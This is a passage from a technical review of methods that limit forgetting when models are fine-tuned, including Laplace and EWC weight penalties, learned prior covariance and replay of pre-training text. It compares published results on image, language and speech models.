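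This study covers only MAP estimates, and the covariance could matter more when averaging over samples. On CIFAR-10, however, the tuned standard baseline did at least as well as the sampling results Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had published.

### The checkpoint matters more than the covariance

*Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024) found even less benefit from the covariance. It used a checkpoint pre-trained to predict the ImageNet labels, whereas the earlier checkpoint came from self-supervised training, which does not use labels. With the new checkpoint and tuned settings, the three priors were within 0.6 points of each other on CIFAR-10 at every size from 100 to 50,000 examples. On 370 pet images, they scored 87.2, 87.2 and 87.1 per cent. Changing the checkpoint improved standard transfer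 on those images by 32.4 points.

The learned covariance also took longer to tune, at about 150 hours on one GPU for the full CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 16 hours for the isotropic prior. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) compares the priors again in eight settings. The learned covariance scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.1 points higher than the isotropic prior, although its tuning used 240 training runs and the isotropic prior's used 144.

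In the 2024 study, Harvey and colleagues also tried to avoid the search by learning the prior's strength from the training data. They maximised a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, but the standard bound was much higher for a model with 28.6 per cent test accuracy than for one with 87.3 per cent. To fix this, they multiplied the log-likelihood by the ratio of weights to examples. With 23 million weights and 1,000 examples, each example then counts 23,000 times, which is hard to defend as an ordinary Bayesian update.

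But it worked reasonably well in practice, and clearly separates the effects of the centre and the covariance. The isotropic and learned covariances gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other in all six tests. With 100 CIFAR-10 examples, both reached 70.6 per cent, while a prior centred on zero reached 60.9 per cent.

A prior may improve more than accuracy. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* reports better calibration from a prior that favours weights whose predictions are uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. But that prior doesn't summarise the pre-training posterior, so its success isn't evidence for fitting the curvature.

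### Forgetting: from Atari games to language models

The original EWC experiments used the scrambled digits of permuted MNIST and a series of Atari games. The penalty preserved earlier skills that ordinary training lost, although on the games it did not perform as well as a separate network for each one. These experiments tested whether a network could keep one narrow skill while learning another, whereas a fine-tuned language model has to keep broad knowledge while learning something narrow. On image tasks, Li and colleagues later found that weighting the penalty by the Fisher information worked significantly better than using the identity matrix, which is evidence that the curvature itself helps.

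Chen and Garner ran the closest test of a Laplace prior on language models. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters on OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, and compared using no penalty with using an isotropic, diagonal (EWC) or Kronecker-factored one. They estimated the curvature from 20,000 examples of the pre-training text and measured forgetting on another 2,000. They averaged all results over five runs.

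The new tasks in the table are judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and predicting the text of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The columns for old text give the rise in average loss per token over the pre-trained model's, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Penalty | 350M: MNLI accuracy (%) | 350M: rise on old text | 1.3B: MNLI accuracy (%) | 1.3B: rise on old text | 1.3B: WikiText-103 perplexity | 1.3B: rise on old text |
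|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 3.53 | 87.7 | 0.74 | 10.53 | 0.78 |
| Isotropic | 83.4 | 0.78 | 87.8 | 0.34 | 10.71 | 0.35 |
| Diagonal | 83.7 | 0.19 | 87.8 | 0.05 | 10.70 | 0.18 |
| Kronecker-factored | 84.2 | 0.11 | 87.8 | 0.02 | 10.70 | 0.03 |

In these three cases, the isotropic penalty prevented 54 to 78 per cent of the rise in loss on old text, the diagonal penalty 76 to 95 per cent, and the Kronecker-factored penalty 96 or 97 per cent. The new-task scores were almost the same throughout. So the centre provides much of the protection, but curvature clearly adds to it, and interactions between weights in the same layer can matter too.

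Tuning the isotropic penalty doesn't close the gap. For the smaller model on MNLI, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced accuracy to 81.5 per cent and left perplexity on old text almost unchanged at 34. The diagonal and Kronecker-factored penalties reduced that perplexity to 18.7 and 17.2, compared with 15.4 before fine-tuning. Making the isotropic penalty ten times weaker gave the highest accuracy in the search, 84.5 per cent, but raised perplexity on old text to 52.5. As in the image experiments, a mild pull towards the pre-trained weights was enough to help with the new task, but using curvature helped preserve performance on the old one.

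The size of the benefit varied. Without any penalty, training the larger model to classify the sentiment of film reviews raised its perplexity on old text only from 11.18 to 11.87, so there was little forgetting to prevent. On a task about duplicate questions, the penalties lowered that model's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Chen and Garner used one learning rate per model and three passes through the data for every method. Fine-tuning without a penalty might have caused less forgetting with a lower learning rate or fewer passes, and that comparison seems worth making given the CIFAR-10 result.

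Their speech experiment showed a larger difference between the two curvature penalties. They adapted a speech synthesiser with 138 million weights to one speaker with an Indian accent, using about 21 minutes of recordings. A separate model scored how closely the synthetic speech matched the real speakers.

| Model | Similarity to new speaker | Similarity to nine other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.216 | 0.293 |
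| Adapter, no penalty | 0.654 | 0.203 |
| Adapter, diagonal penalty | 0.633 | 0.224 |
| Adapter, Kronecker-factored penalty | 0.648 | 0.280 |

The diagonal penalty prevented about a quarter of the loss on the other speakers, and the Kronecker-factored penalty prevented 86 per cent. Making the diagonal penalty ten times stronger raised the score for other speakers to 0.270 but lowered the score for the new speaker to 0.575.

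### Weight penalties against replay

In many tests of forgetting, a model learns a series of tasks and then has to perform all of them. Han and colleagues report results from such tests for T5-Large, a language model with about 770 million weights. The scores are percentage accuracy after the last task, averaged over all the tasks.

| Method | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, no protection | 39.3 | 4.2 |
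| EWC | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| Adapter with replay | 73.3 | 73.6 |

EWC helped a great deal on the longer sequence but still scored far below replay. The combined score doesn't show whether the model trained with EWC forgot the old tasks or was too constrained to learn the new ones. Forgetting was much milder in a larger model. Without protection against forgetting, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 74.9 per cent on four tasks and 65.9 on fifteen, and replay raised these scores to 76.6 and 73.5. The comparison for that model does not include EWC.

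*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of several methods over 100 tasks, including replay, distillation and a weight penalty. Each task was to memorise the answers to 50 or 100 questions, and the model never saw the old examples again. For replay, the model from the previous task generated 300 texts, and the new model learned to match its next-token probabilities on them. For distillation, the new model matched the old one's probabilities on the new task's own text. The weight penalty was Synaptic Intelligence, which has the same diagonal form as EWC but weights each parameter by how much its movement reduced the loss during earlier training.

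They tested every combination of these three methods with two ways of handling adapters: keeping a single adapter throughout, or merging it into the model after each task and starting a new one. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to final accuracy, averaged over all combinations of the others.

| Method added | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
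| Weight penalty | 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Distillation | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Replay | 9.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Merging adapters | 5.9 | 14.9 | 20.5 |

Replay helped considerably more than either the weight penalty or distillation on all three datasets. No method was enough by itself. The best kept 8.1 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 1.2 per cent for plain fine-tuning, and all four together kept 34.9 per cent. Nearly all the answers were correct immediately after each task, so the differences come mainly from forgetting.

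The experiment put weight penalties at a disadvantage in one respect, because merging replaces the adapter's two small matrices after every task while the importance values still refer to the old ones. The penalty can therefore protect the wrong numbers. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain why the penalty worked poorly with merging on the random symbols. Chen and Garner used a penalty on the change to the full weight matrix, which wouldn't have this problem.

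The experiment also provides little evidence about a prior fitted to pre-training, because none of the protective methods was active during the first task and the weight penalty used importance measured only on the memorisation tasks. Accuracy on general mathematics and knowledge tests fell substantially with all the methods.

### One per cent of the pre-training text

The simplest form of replay for pre-training knowledge is to mix some of the original text into the fine-tuning data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much is needed. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned all the weights on text from twelve domains, such as computer code, emails and mathematics. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the original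 text made up 0 to 5 per cent of the mixture.

One per cent was enough to prevent most of the forgetting in many cases, with almost no effect on the loss in the new domain. When fine-tuning data were scarce, some old text even improved the new-domain loss, because it reduced overfitting. The researchers summarised the pre-training loss after fine-tuning with the formula

$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+\frac{a\,M^{b}}{\big((1+c\,p)\,D\big)^{s}}+e,$$

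where $M$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $D$ the number of weights and $p$ the fraction of old text. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$, $s$ and $e$ differ between domains. For the 41-million-weight model fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of code, the formula gives a rise in pre-training loss of about 0.62 without old text and 0.15 with 1 per cent. For the largest model, the corresponding figures are 0.12 and 0.06.

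Old text can't remove the constant $e$, which is about 0.05 in most domains. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training. Raising the rate undoes some of the progress from the final stage of pre-training, whatever the model trains on.

The benefit of old text also depends on the domain. According to the fitted constants, 1 per cent removes about 96 per cent of the middle term for mathematics, which differs greatly from the pre-training text, but only about half for Wikipedia articles.

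Early stopping did not solve the problem of forgetting. Every run already used it, since all these figures come from the point where the loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest. Forgetting increases throughout fine-tuning, and the old knowledge can be seriously damaged well before the best point to stop for the new task. Stopping sooner would reduce the damage but leave the new task partly unlearned.

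A mixture with 1 per cent old text gives pre-training far less weight than Bayes' rule would. The largest model was pre-trained on 100 billion tokens, over 3,000 times as many as in the largest fine-tuning set. Full Bayesian updating would give the average pre-training loss over 3,000 times the weight of the average fine-tuning loss, whereas the mixture gives it about a hundredth of the fine-tuning loss's weight. This corresponds to a covariance scaling factor of about 330,000. The correspondence is inexact because the runs stopped early, but it shows that a developer can protect most of the old knowledge while giving pre-training much less than its full weight.

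### When old text is scarce

Replay uses the real pre-training loss, so unlike a Gaussian it stays accurate however far the weights move. It also requires little text. In one typical run by Bethune and colleagues, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old text when it reached its best new-domain loss. Estimating the Fisher information normally requires some pre-training text too, so a developer who can fit the prior can usually use replay instead.

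The balance may change when there is very little old text. In long fine-tuning runs with few old tokens, Bethune and colleagues' smallest model saw the same passages many times and began to overfit them. A diagonal penalty seems to need much less old text. For the smaller OPT model on MNLI, Chen and Garner got a perplexity on old text of 18.6 with curvature estimated from just 20 examples, and 18.7 with 20,000. With the Kronecker-factored penalty, perplexity was worse with 20 examples, at 21.4, but 200 examples brought it to 17.6, close to its best result.

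A developer who keeps the training data private could still publish the Fisher information with the weights. In that case, the strongest alternative may be to have the model generate its own replay data. Zhang and colleagues did this, but they tested it on memorised answers, not on knowledge from pre-training.

None of these studies compares a Kronecker-factored penalty with replay on the same language model and the same amount of old text. Chen and Garner did not test replay, and Bethune and colleagues did not test a weight penalty. Their results are hard to compare directly because one team trained small adapters and the other trained all the weights.
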